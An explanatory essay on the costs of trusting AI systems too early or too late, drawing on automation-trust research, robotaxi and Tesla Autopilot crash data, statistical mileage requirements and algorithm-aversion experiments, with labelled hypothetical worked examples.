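# Trusting AI Too Early or Too Late: What Each Error Costs

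## What it means to trust an AI system too early or too late

While an AI system is still improving, people can trust it too early, by relying on it for a task before it does that task better than the alternative, or too late, by continuing to refuse it after it does. Both mistakes cause harm, including deaths when the task is driving.

In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road. McGee's attention was on his phone, and the Tesla hit a parked car at more than 60 miles per hour, killing a woman and injuring her boyfriend. "I trusted the technology too much," McGee testified, as Axios reported in *Tesla Autopilot verdict sends a chill across the industry* (2025).

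New York City may be making the opposite mistake by trusting driverless taxis too late. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was running them in 10 other US cities by June 2026, but opposition from the mayor, the taxi lobby and unions had kept it out of New York, according to Popa's *New York City has defeated Waymo* (2026). That summer, a team at Hunter College compared Waymo's crash record with that of New York's for-hire vehicles. Its first report found Waymo less safe, but the corrected version found that Waymo had 62% fewer crashes with an injury, according to Nessen's *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (2026). This doesn't establish that New York is wrong to wait, because Waymo runs no taxi service there and its crash data must come largely from other cities.

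### The crossover point

Trust is a person's belief that a system will do a given task well enough. Reliance is acting on the system's output or leaving the task to it. People often have one without the other. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on the subject, mentions operators who trust a system but don't use it because they have no time to switch it on, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. An employee can also have to use a tool that she thinks is poor. Only reliance hurts or helps anyone, so a count of harm has to start from what people did.

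Not everyone distinguishes trust from reliance. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, uses "trust in AI" to mean reliance under uncertainty, because experimenters rarely observe trust directly and instead measure behavior such as taking advice or delegating a decision.

Whether reliance was a mistake depends on what would have happened without the system. That is the baseline: an average driver, say, or an unaided doctor, or no help at all. The choice of baseline can change the answer. Sam Schwartz, the former New York traffic commissioner who led the Hunter College team, told Nessen that Waymo's cars would prove safer than general traffic and, "at some point", clearly safer than professional drivers, who crash less per mile. A car could therefore beat the average driver years before it beats a taxi driver. (The team's own corrected figures suggest that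 Waymo has already passed both.)

The crossover point is when using the system, as people really use it, starts to cause less harm than the baseline. How people use the system matters most for partial automation, the kind McGee had, because safety depends on the software and the driver together. The software might hold a lane more steadily than most people do, but the combination might still be more dangerous than the driver alone if the driver has stopped watching the road. Two fatal crashes in 2024 involved BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation. According to Collision Repair Mag's *ADAS Oversight*, neither the driver nor the system braked or steered in the moments before impact in either crash. Investigators at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that overreliance on the automation contributed to both.

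Premature trust is relying on a system for a task before its crossover point. Premature distrust is continuing to refuse a system after its crossover point because of a premature judgment, made on early evidence and never revisited. Refusing a system before the crossover point is not an error, and neither is relying on it afterwards, even if it then fails. One bad outcome cannot show which side of the point a person was on. Determining that requires comparing the harm that occurred over many uses with the harm the baseline would have caused.

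### Misuse and disuse

Researchers had names for both errors before the current wave of AI. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley reviewed how people work with automation and distinguished misuse from disuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that the operator fails to monitor it or makes biased decisions, while disuse is neglecting or underusing it.

Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which can stop operators from using a system that is technically good. A warning device might catch 99% of real faults and give a false alarm in only 1% of checks where nothing is wrong. If a real fault occurs once in 10,000 checks, those checks will produce about 100 false alarms and one true one. About 99 in 100 alarms will be false, so the operator learns to ignore them. Parasuraman and Riley argue that the blame often lies with whoever set the alarm's threshold without considering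 how rare the danger was.

An operator can also err by misjudging the manual alternative. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) treats both errors as wrong choices between an automated option and a manual one. The causes it lists include failing to notice that there is a choice and misjudging how useful either option is. A driver who overrates his own driving will switch off a good system even if he judges the system correctly.

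Two psychological tendencies contribute to these errors. Automation bias is following a system's wrong output, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) calls the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. McGee made an error of omission when he expected the car to warn him and brake. Algorithm aversion is avoiding an algorithm that outperforms the human alternative, typically after seeing the algorithm err.

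Both tendencies depend on the situation rather than being fixed traits. Irlenbusch finds that people rely on AI selectively, depending on the setting, and researchers have also documented "algorithm appreciation", a preference for algorithmic over human judgement in some tasks. Automation bias is also distinct from premature trust. A doctor who accepts a system's wrong result may harm that patient, but her reliance is not premature if, over a thousand patients, the system still leaves them better off than she would alone. Automation bias does push the crossover point later, because the system has to be good enough to make up for people paying less attention.

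### Calibrated trust

Lee and See argue that people misuse or disuse automation when their trust in it doesn't match its capability. They open with examples of both. Pilots trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and did not take over as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to notice a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

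Their central picture is a graph with the automation's capability along one axis and the person's trust along the other. On the diagonal, trust equals capability, and this is calibrated trust: trust that matches the system's real reliability on the task at hand. Above the diagonal lies overtrust, which leads to misuse, and below it lies distrust, which leads to disuse. Lee and See add that a person can be near the diagonal on average and still trust badly, in two ways:

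- Poor resolution means that large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. Someone who gives every chatbot the same middling confidence has this problem, whichever chatbot it is.
- Low specificity means that trust attaches to the whole system and fails to follow its parts or its circumstances. A driver with high functional specificity trusts the cruise control and the lane-keeping to different degrees. One with high temporal specificity trusts both less when it starts to snow.

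Lee and See sort the information that trust is based on into performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that). Most users of a consumer product know only its performance, and only what they have seen of it themselves. Michigan Public (2025) reported from the trial that McGee had been through the same intersection 30 or 40 times before the crash. Even if the system had been on and worked correctly every time, 40 trips without a failure could not rule out a failure rate of 7% per trip at the usual 95% confidence level. Information about purpose would have been more useful here. Lawyers for the victims argued that Autopilot was never meant for that kind of road.

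### A target that moves

A crew can learn once how much to trust an autopilot that stays the same for twenty years, and then maintain that calibration. But when a system improves from one version to the next, it moves along the capability axis of Lee and See's graph. A person whose trust was exactly on the diagonal, where trust matches capability, then ends up below it, trusting the system too little, even though her level of trust hasn't changed.

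In an invented example, unaided doctors miss 10 of every 100 tumours, while a new system misses 16 in its first year, 8 in its second and 4 in its third. A hospital that tests the system in its first year is right to reject it. If the hospital keeps to that decision, it misses 2 more tumours per 100 in the second year than it would with the system, and 6 more in the third. The decision becomes wrong even though the original test was sound and the people who ran it were competent.

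A judgement that a system can be trusted can also become outdated. A software update can introduce a fault, or the company can extend the product to places where it performs worse. Human drivers, the baseline for comparison, can also improve as they get better brakes and warnings. Users often have little chance to keep up with these changes. Kahn and colleagues point out that drivers may get new automated features through an over-the-air update with some written notes, but no exam or certificate. They also cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable system then placed the same trust in others that might be less capable, which is an example of low specificity.

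### One product, many crossover points

By this definition, the question "Is this AI better than people yet?" usually has no single answer, because the crossover point depends on the combination of task, user and setting.

In November 2026, California banned Waymo's cars from freeways, and the company then paused freeway driving across the country, as Aguilar Prieto reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). Waymo had previously allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas. The ban does not prove that the cars are worse than people on freeways, since a regulator can be wrong. But both the company and the state treated freeways separately from city streets, and they were right to, because a driving record on one kind of road is only limited evidence about another.

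The right time to start trusting an AI system also depends on the user. Suppose a system gets 90% of diagnoses right and two doctors simply adopt its answers. A doctor who is right 80% of the time unaided becomes more accurate, while one who is right 95% of the time becomes less accurate. The system has passed the crossover point, where relying on it is better than not relying on it, for the first doctor but not for the second. For a patient with no doctor, that point may have come much earlier, or may not have come yet if bad advice does more harm than no advice.

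One person can therefore make both errors about the same product. A driver might keep her car's collision warning switched off because it beeped at parked vans in its first month, even though an update has fixed that and it would now catch hazards she misses. On the motorway, she might let the same car steer while she answers messages. If asked, she might say she trusts the car about the right amount, and that might be true on average, even though she misjudges both features.

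### Who can make the errors

Users, the organisations that buy or deploy an AI system, and the regulators who permit it all decide how much a society relies on it. Any of them can trust it too early or too late, and a single crash can involve more than one error. The jury in the McGee case found Tesla partly responsible. The victims' side argued that Tesla had misled customers about Autopilot and let them use it on unsuitable roads. Tesla's lawyer replied that the company tells drivers to keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel.

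Users have the least information and often have to deal with somebody else's mistake. Parasuraman and Riley used a fourth term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for how it affects the people still doing it. Abuse promotes both misuse and disuse. For example, a company that leaves its staff with nothing to do but watch a screen should expect them to stop paying attention.

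Organisations can build either error into their procedures. Kahn and colleagues compare the US Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's AEGIS combat system. Army practice favoured the machine's judgement, and operators followed its incorrect directions. In the Navy, where practice favoured human judgement, a bias against the automation caused the harm. They also cite the UK Post Office, which preferred to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing rather than that its accounting software was faulty. The faulty software, which did not use AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters.

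A company that sells AI may also profit when its customers trust the AI too much. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, model a maker who chooses how accurate to make an AI and a user who decides whether to buy it and how hard to think for herself. If the user judges the accuracy correctly, it is best to make her pay for all the damage to others, because she will then pay less for a worse product, which gives the maker reason to invest the right amount. If she overestimates the accuracy, this incentive no longer works. The maker can exploit her mistake by investing too little or too much in accuracy, and she thinks too little for herself. Under certain conditions, moving part of the liability to the maker can reduce both problems. This result comes from a model with one maker and one representative user, and the paper does not test it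 against data.

Regulators decide for everyone at once. A ban stops even people who have judged a system correctly from using it, while approval exposes bystanders who never chose it. Regulators can also permit a system on condition that a human stays in it. *Driverless rideshares* (FOX 9, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Minneapolis City Council failed to override the mayor's veto of an ordinance that would have required a person in every autonomous vehicle. *Autonomous Tesla Cybercabs hit the streets of New York City* (Khalifeh, 2026) reports that New York has let Tesla test its Cybercabs with someone behind the wheel. Requiring a human may be the cautious choice, but it creates a different system with its own crossover point, which depends on whether that person pays attention.

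Some people refuse AI systems without misjudging their reliability. Irlenbusch warns against reading all resistance to AI as irrational aversion, since some of it rests on principle, such as a concern for human agency or dignity. In New York, Nessen found people worried that self-driving cars would put thousands of drivers out of work, flood the streets with vehicles, and be hacked by terrorists. A city that keeps out safer cars to protect those jobs may understand the crash data, but it still accepts extra crashes. Voters need some idea of how many to decide whether protecting the jobs is worth it.

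## How to estimate the net harm of each error

Net harm is the harm that occurred minus the harm the baseline would have caused over the same number of uses. Let h_A(t) be the harm per use with the system at time t, and h_B the harm per use under the baseline. h_A(t) measures harm with the system as people actually use it, including when drivers are inattentive. Both figures need the same unit, such as deaths, or injuries weighted by severity. The crossover point is the time when h_A(t) falls to h_B.

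The cost of premature trust is the sum, over every period before the crossover, of

uses × (h_A(t) − h_B)

The cost of premature distrust is the sum, over every period of refusal after the crossover, of

forgone uses × (h_B − h_A(t))

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, people do a task a million times a year, and the usual method causes 10 harms per million uses. A new system causes 30 per million at release, and that rate halves every year. The new system matches the usual method after about 1.6 years, when its rate has fallen to 10 per million.

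If everyone uses the system from the first day, it initially causes 20 more harms per million uses than the baseline, and this excess shrinks to zero at the crossover 1.6 years later. Over that period, the system causes about 29 harms and the baseline would have caused about 16, so trusting the system too early causes about 13 extra harms.

If everyone waits for the crossover but then refuses to use the system for another 1.6 years, the delay causes only about 6 extra harms, because a system that has just passed the baseline is barely better than it. As the system improves, the total rises to 13 after about 2.5 years of refusal and 86 after ten.

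Trusting a system too early can cause harm at a high rate, because a new system can be many times worse than the baseline, but this harm ends as the system matures. Distrusting a system for too long can cause harm indefinitely, but at most at the baseline rate, here 10 harms per million uses, because even a perfect system could prevent only the harm that the baseline causes.

Early trust ends this way only if the system keeps improving. If its rate levelled off at 12 per million, it would never reach the crossover, and it would cause 2 extra harms a year for as long as people used it.

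### Faster improvement, slower adoption

The table changes how fast the system improves and keeps the rest of the example the same.

| Harm rate halves every | Crossover | Cost of full use before the crossover | Cost of refusing for 2.5 years after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.8 years | 6.5 harms | 18 harms |
| 1 year | 1.6 years | 13 harms | 13 harms |
| 2 years | 3.2 years | 26 harms | 8 harms |

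The faster an AI system improves, the less harm comes from trusting it too early and the more harm comes from trusting it too late. People may therefore disagree about which error is worse because they disagree about how fast the system will improve.

The harm from each error also depends on growth. If the number of uses per year climbs steadily from zero to a million at the crossover, trusting the system early adds about 4 harms instead of 13. Total uses fall by half, but harm falls by more than two thirds because most uses now come when the system is nearly as good as the baseline. Growth after the crossover increases the harm from refusing the system. If the number of times people do the task doubles every year from then on, refusing for 1.6 years adds 13 harms instead of 6.

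All of this assumes the system improves at the same pace however many people use it. If it improves partly because people use it, holding back also delays the crossover.

### Missing exposure data

The number of times a real system has been used is often unknown. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes involving driverless cars or partial automation. It doesn't require them to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from these reports alone.

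In April 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, asked the regulator, NHTSA, to make every company report its monthly mileage by location (IIHS, 2026). NHTSA kept its crash-reporting order as it was. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for safety defects that is not currently designed for normalised comparisons. That purpose is reasonable, since one crash report can be enough to start a defect investigation, but the order leaves the net harm unknown.

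Incident counts can show the wrong trend if they aren't adjusted for exposure, such as miles driven. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), incidents per million autonomous miles fell from about 9.4 in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, while miles driven rose about 3.3 times, so the number of incidents nearly doubled even though the rate fell. Part of the fall in the rate may be due to a change in reporting rules, because in June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some crashes with less than $1,000 of damage.

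There is even less data on other uses of AI. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, has collected more than 1,200 incidents, mostly from news reports. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, warns that the database overrepresents attention-grabbing cases and can't easily capture harms that don't occur as separate events, such as the effect on education of relying too much on AI. The database also isn't well suited to recording harm from premature distrust. If a doctor ignores a correct AI result and the patient dies, the death looks like an ordinary medical error.

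### Baselines that do not match

Even when a count and a mileage are both available, they may not cover the same driving. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles. Its incidents come from several jurisdictions and include near misses, while its miles come only from California. The paper itself advises caution, and the rate's similarity to the roughly 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for US drivers is very weak evidence about safety.

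Tesla's reports on Autopilot show how much the baseline can change the answer. For the first quarter of 2021, Tesla originally reported the equivalent of 24 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot on, and 49 when people drove themselves with safety features such as automatic emergency braking active. Autopilot therefore seemed to halve the crash rate. In January 2023, Tesla revised its past reports and put all driving without Autopilot into one category. The revised rates for the same quarter were 22 with Autopilot and 102 without it, so Autopilot now seemed to cut the crash rate by almost 80%.

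Goodall (2024), in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, found the new baseline hard to explain because it nearly equalled the old rate for cars without active safety features, even though automatic braking comes on by default at the start of every drive. Tesla may have left out some crashes that happened with the features active, but Goodall could not confirm this from the published figures. Neither baseline accounted for road type, although until November 2022 drivers used Autopilot almost entirely on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets.

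A similar dispute surrounds Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable partial automation. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two senators complained that Tesla had compared its airbag crashes with national crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a broader category that includes many milder ones. It had also compared fairly new Teslas with the much older average American car. Electrek, drawing on a Reuters investigation, estimated that the mismatched crash categories inflated the comparison threefold. Tesla acknowledges that its method relies on assumptions but calls the safety improvement "clear and undeniable", and points to its comparison between Teslas using the system and Teslas driven manually. That comparison accounts for the age of the cars but not for drivers choosing when to switch the system on.

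An analyst with no product to sell can also get the baseline wrong. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, describes a study of a driverless fleet in San Francisco. The fleet first drove in areas where the human crash rate was below the county average. After its commercial launch it moved into denser areas, and the human rate where it drove rose to more than 30% above the average. Using the county average throughout would have made the cars look too safe at first and too dangerous later.

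Scanlon and colleagues also criticise studies that count crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for driverless cars. A collision between two human drivers then counts once when it should count twice, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted in Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem*, argues that we still don't know whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver.

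### Different reporting thresholds

Driverless-car companies have to report many minor collisions that a human driver would never mention to the police. IIHS reviewed the federal records and excluded a quarter of them because the incident was not on a public road, a person was driving, or there was no crash. Of the remaining crashes, 78% were milder than the ones human drivers typically report.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted only crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. If the share of reportable crashes was the same for Waymo as for the whole dataset, counting every crash would have made Waymo's rate about 45% higher than the human rate.

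Police data are also incomplete. Tesla cites a NHTSA estimate that 60% of crashes with only property damage, and 32% of crashes with injuries, are not reported to the police. Without correcting for this, a baseline makes human drivers seem safer than they are.

With partial automation, crashes involving the AI can be the ones that are undercounted. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer may not hear about a crash unless the owner reports it, so a company whose cars transmit detailed data can appear to have more crashes because it knows about more of them. According to the senators' letter, a severe crash can also destroy the equipment that would have reported it. The senators also object that Tesla attributes a crash to Full Self-Driving only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. The shorter window can miss crashes in which the software created the danger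 and the driver took over too late.

Severity is also hard to match. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes in which only the driverless car needed towing and 159 in which only the other vehicle did. Driverless cars are usually the ones that get hit, often while stationary, so damage alone doesn't explain the gap. Companies tow a driverless car whenever it can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight, so "needed towing" doesn't indicate the same severity for driverless cars as for other vehicles.

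Jang also found that 28% of the driverless crashes in one comparison involved an injury, against 66% of the crashes with human drivers. But about half of the driverless cars were empty. When someone was inside, 44% of the driverless crashes involved an injury, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. An empty car has no occupants to hurt, but if harm is measured per passenger trip, any harm the car does on its way to pick up the passenger counts too.

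### Rare, severe harms

Deaths matter most but are too rare to measure quickly. In 2013 the US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that their rate was lower.

Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving one mile without a death is R = 1 − F, and the chance of driving n miles without one is Rⁿ, if each mile is independent of the others. Suppose that the cars are only as safe as human drivers, so that F = 0.0000000109. They could still go a long way without a death by luck. To have 95% confidence that their rate is lower, we need enough miles to reduce the chance of such luck to 5%:

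Rⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(R)

The top of the fraction is about −3. When F is this small, the bottom is almost exactly −F. So n is about 3 divided by 0.0000000109, or 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. (The 7% figure for McGee's 40 trips comes from the same equation, with n = 40.)

This is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. After one death the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. If the cars' true death rate is 20% below the human rate, a test of about 5 billion miles has a 50% chance of detecting the difference at 95% confidence. Raising that chance to 80% takes more than 11 billion miles.

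Kalra and Paddock point out that a test can indicate that the cars are better when they aren't, or fail to show that they are better when they are. The 5-billion-mile test limits the chance of the first mistake to 5% but leaves a 50% chance of the second, so a regulator who uses it guards much more strictly against trusting the cars too early than against trusting them too late.

Evidence about more common harms accumulates faster. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough. Analysts can estimate deaths from injuries, but this would mislead them about a car that avoids ordinary collisions and very occasionally does something catastrophic.

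Mileage is less of an obstacle than it was. Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote, and Waymo, which grew out of that project, passed 200 million in February 2026. Another objection is that Kalra and Paddock treat the car as if nothing were known about it except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence developers already had from earlier precautions. That would reduce the miles needed, provided the earlier evidence is good.

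The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same, which can delay trust in an improving system. In the invented example, a city might watch the system operate elsewhere, at a steady million uses a year, and wait for its whole record to beat the baseline. After two years the system causes 7.5 harms per million uses, already better than the baseline's 10, but its average since launch is still 16. The average doesn't fall to 10 until about four years after launch. By then the city has refused the system for 2.5 years too long, resulting in 13 extra harms. The city could look only at the latest version's record, but that record would cover fewer uses.

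### When to rely on a system despite uncertainty

People usually have to decide before they know which side of the crossover they are on. Let p be the probability that the system is better than the baseline. If it is better, relying on it prevents some amount of harm, the gain. If it is worse, relying on it causes some amount of extra harm, the loss. Relying on it reduces expected harm when p × gain is greater than (1 − p) × loss, which is the same as

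p > loss / (loss + gain)

Pauker and Kassirer derived a rule of this form for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above a threshold. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives this threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't.

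Suppose the baseline causes 10 harms per million uses and a new system causes either 5 or 30. The possible gain is 5 and the possible loss is 20, so people should rely on the new system only if they are more than 80% sure it is better. If the bad possibility is 12 instead of 30, the loss is only 2 and the threshold falls to 29%. Using a system that is probably slightly worse would then make sense, because it might be much better.

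Someone who always demands 95% certainty is acting as if the loss were always 19 times the gain. (A 95% confidence level in a statistical test is something else. It limits how often the test would pass a system that is no better, and doesn't give the probability that this particular system is better.)

Finding out more is often a third option. Pauker and Kassirer's paper has two thresholds, and further testing is the best choice for cases that fall between them. A hospital in that position could run an AI system on its scans for a few months without showing the results to its doctors, and then compare those results with the doctors' own readings.

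### Should harms from the two errors count equally?

So far, we have counted a death from using a system too early the same as a death from refusing it too long, and many people would object to this. The woman killed by McGee's Tesla was an identifiable person who had not agreed to take part in anything. If a city keeps out cars that are safer than its drivers, some people will die as a result, but nobody will know which deaths the cars would have prevented. Tech Brew mentions evidence that people hold self-driving cars to a higher standard than human drivers, so matching the human record might not be enough to win their trust.

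One argument for giving imposed harm more weight is that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one patient to save two others. Another argument is that a company that releases an unproven system on public roads collects the revenue while exposing pedestrians to a risk they didn't choose. A practical worry is that the lives saved by moving early are a forecast, often made by whoever is selling the system, and counting them in full would reward optimistic forecasts.

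The argument for counting all harm equally is that the victims of delay are just as real, even if we can't identify them. They didn't consent either, since a pedestrian hit by a drunk driver never agreed to that risk. And if people didn't know which group they would end up in, they would have reason to choose whichever policy led to the fewest deaths. This last argument is weaker when a policy shifts risk from some people to others. If a system made passengers much safer and cyclists slightly less safe, cyclists could reasonably object even if total deaths fell.

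A weight can represent the disagreement in the calculation. Djulbegovic and colleagues let a patient weight harm from treatment more or less heavily than harm from the disease. If harm from relying on an AI system has a weight of w, the threshold becomes w × loss / (w × loss + gain). When the possible loss and gain are equal, a weight of 3 raises the threshold from 50% to 75%.

Giving moderately more weight to the harms a technology causes than to those it prevents often doesn't change the conclusion. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that airbags killed 320 people in the US by the start of 2009 and saved 50,457 between 1975 and 2017. Even someone who thought a death caused by an airbag was 100 times as bad as a death an airbag could have prevented should favour airbags.

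The weight matters more near the crossover. In the invented example, someone who counts every harm from the system three times would wait until it caused fewer than 3.3 harms per million uses, which takes about 3.2 years instead of 1.6. During the extra wait, about 6 harms occur that the system would have prevented. Anyone who favours such a weight should be willing to justify those harms.

Lack of consent seems a better reason to give some deaths extra weight than whether we can name the victim, but it doesn't apply to every use of AI. It is strongest for bystanders and weakest for a patient who knows how often a system errs and chooses it anyway. Deaths from trusting a system too early may also make people refuse it for years after it has become safer. The harm from that refusal should be included in the total harm of trusting too early, even if every death counts the same.

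## How errors change trust, and how early trust leads to later distrust

People who have never used a system have to guess how good it is, and they often guess too high. The first mistake they see lowers their trust, sometimes so far that they stop using a system that is still better than the alternative. After that they no longer see its results, so they may not notice when it improves. In laboratory experiments, psychologists have reproduced both the high initial trust and the sharp drop. There is much less evidence about how long the distrust lasts.

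### Giving up a better algorithm

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people earned money for accurate forecasts. In the first, 361 people used application data to predict how well business students had done. Before the paid round, some made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answers, some saw how a statistical model did on 15 students, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own next ten forecasts or the model's.

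The model was off by 23 percentiles on average in the practice round, and people by 27. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't, even if they had watched it beat them. The pattern was the same when people could bet on a stranger's forecasts instead of their own. It also appeared when people ranked US states by airline passengers, a task on which their errors were almost twice the model's. (In the first of two airline experiments, the drop among people who had seen the model win could have been chance, but a repeat with 1,036 people confirmed it.)

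In that repeat, people who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. People who had seen it work expected about 15, which was closer, yet they were more likely to make the wrong bet. Knowing a model's error rate doesn't help people choose well if they don't compare it with their own.

Misjudging the comparison is only part of the explanation. Even among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to get an answer exactly right, 63% bet on it if they hadn't seen it err, compared with 55% if they had. The difference is modest, and many people kept using the model after seeing its mistakes.

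Many people will use a model they know is imperfect if they can adjust its forecasts slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) told 288 people that a model for predicting students' test scores was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use it when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but 76% did when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In a second experiment, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not adjust it, 71% when they could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles, and 68% when the limit was 2 percentiles. People who could adjust the model also forecast more accurately, because more of them used it.

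Giving people too much control over a model's forecasts can cancel the benefit of getting them to use it. In an airline version of their experiment with 1,040 people, Dietvorst and colleagues let one group change half of the model's forecasts by any amount. That group used the model far more than people who couldn't change its forecasts, but was no more accurate, partly because it made such large changes.

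### Preferring the algorithm

Other experiments seem to contradict these. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them advice, and let them guess again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Half were told that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. (Both were true, because the algorithm averaged other people's guesses.) The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

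weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

In experiments by Logg and colleagues, people changed their estimates more when they thought advice came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from people. When they guessed a weight, they moved on average 45% of the way toward the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from people. For example, someone who guessed 143 pounds, was advised 163 and changed to 152 moved 45% of the way. The gap was similar when people predicted the chart position of songs (37% against 21%) and whether one stranger would be attracted to another (38% against 26%). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

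The two sets of results are compatible because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. Most of Dietvorst's participants also chose the model when they knew nothing about its performance. People therefore tend to start out willing to use an algorithm and become less willing after seeing it err.

Trust in an algorithm also depends on what people compare it with. Logg's participants preferred an algorithm to strangers, but this preference weakened when the alternative was their own judgement. People underweight advice from almost anyone, so someone who rejects an algorithm may be overconfident rather than suspicious of machines. Experts may be especially prone to overconfidence. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. This could limit the benefits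 of AI in fields where experts decide whether to follow it.

Visible errors don't always make people reject a system. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment in which people still preferred a computer's advice on logic problems after seeing it err. Some systems' errors are also hard to see. The participants in *Algorithm Aversion* saw the right answer after every practice forecast, whereas someone who asks a chatbot a question often never learns whether the answer was true. We should therefore expect trust in language models to fall more slowly, and stay too high for longer, when people can't check the answers than when they can.

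### The timing and severity of errors

A system's accuracy doesn't fully determine how much people trust it. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images that an AI had supposedly classified. Some participants played military operators looking for security risks, and others played social media moderators protecting children. Most saw the AI raise one false alarm, which was either mild or severe and came at the start, at the end or at a random point. The rest saw no error. Everyone then rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

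Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. The effect was clearest in the military role, where a severe final error reduced trust by 0.85 points compared with no error. In the social media role, none of the differences was statistically significant.

This is weaker evidence than the forecasting experiments. Each of the 16 groups had about 23 people, and the combined effect of timing and severity was no longer significant when Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no error. They also asked about trust immediately after the last image, so late errors were always recent when participants answered. Their answers might have differed a week later, and a trust rating doesn't show whether someone would stop using the system.

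Several participants who saw an error on the first image recovered their trust. One wrote that the AI went from bad to "surprisingly really good". But these participants had to look at the other 13 images. Outside an experiment, someone who stops using the AI after a serious early error doesn't see the correct answers that follow.

### From trusting too early to trusting too late

People who trust a system too much tend to correct their mistake, because each use gives them another chance to see it fail, though that failure may be a crash. People who distrust a system and stop using it don't get this feedback. A driver who has switched off a feature, for example, won't learn about its updates unless she tries it again or hears about them from someone else.

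Beliefs about algorithms can prolong the distrust. Participants in *Algorithm Aversion* thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. They were right, because that model never changed. But someone who believes the same of a system that improves every few months will keep refusing to use it for too long.

When people trust a system too early and it fails, they can end up refusing to use it even after it has become safer than the baseline, and that refusal can do as much harm as the early use. In the invented example from the previous section, the system's harm rate halves every year and falls below the baseline after 1.6 years. Suppose everyone uses the system from the first day, stops after a scandal at the end of the first year, and doesn't return until 2.5 years after the rate crosses the baseline. The year of use causes about 12 extra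 harms, and the refusal causes about 13 more.

This total should count only the extra refusal that an early failure causes after the crossover. Stopping before the crossover is the right decision, even if a scandal prompts it. Some people would have refused the system anyway, and an early failure can also lead the maker to fix a fault sooner.

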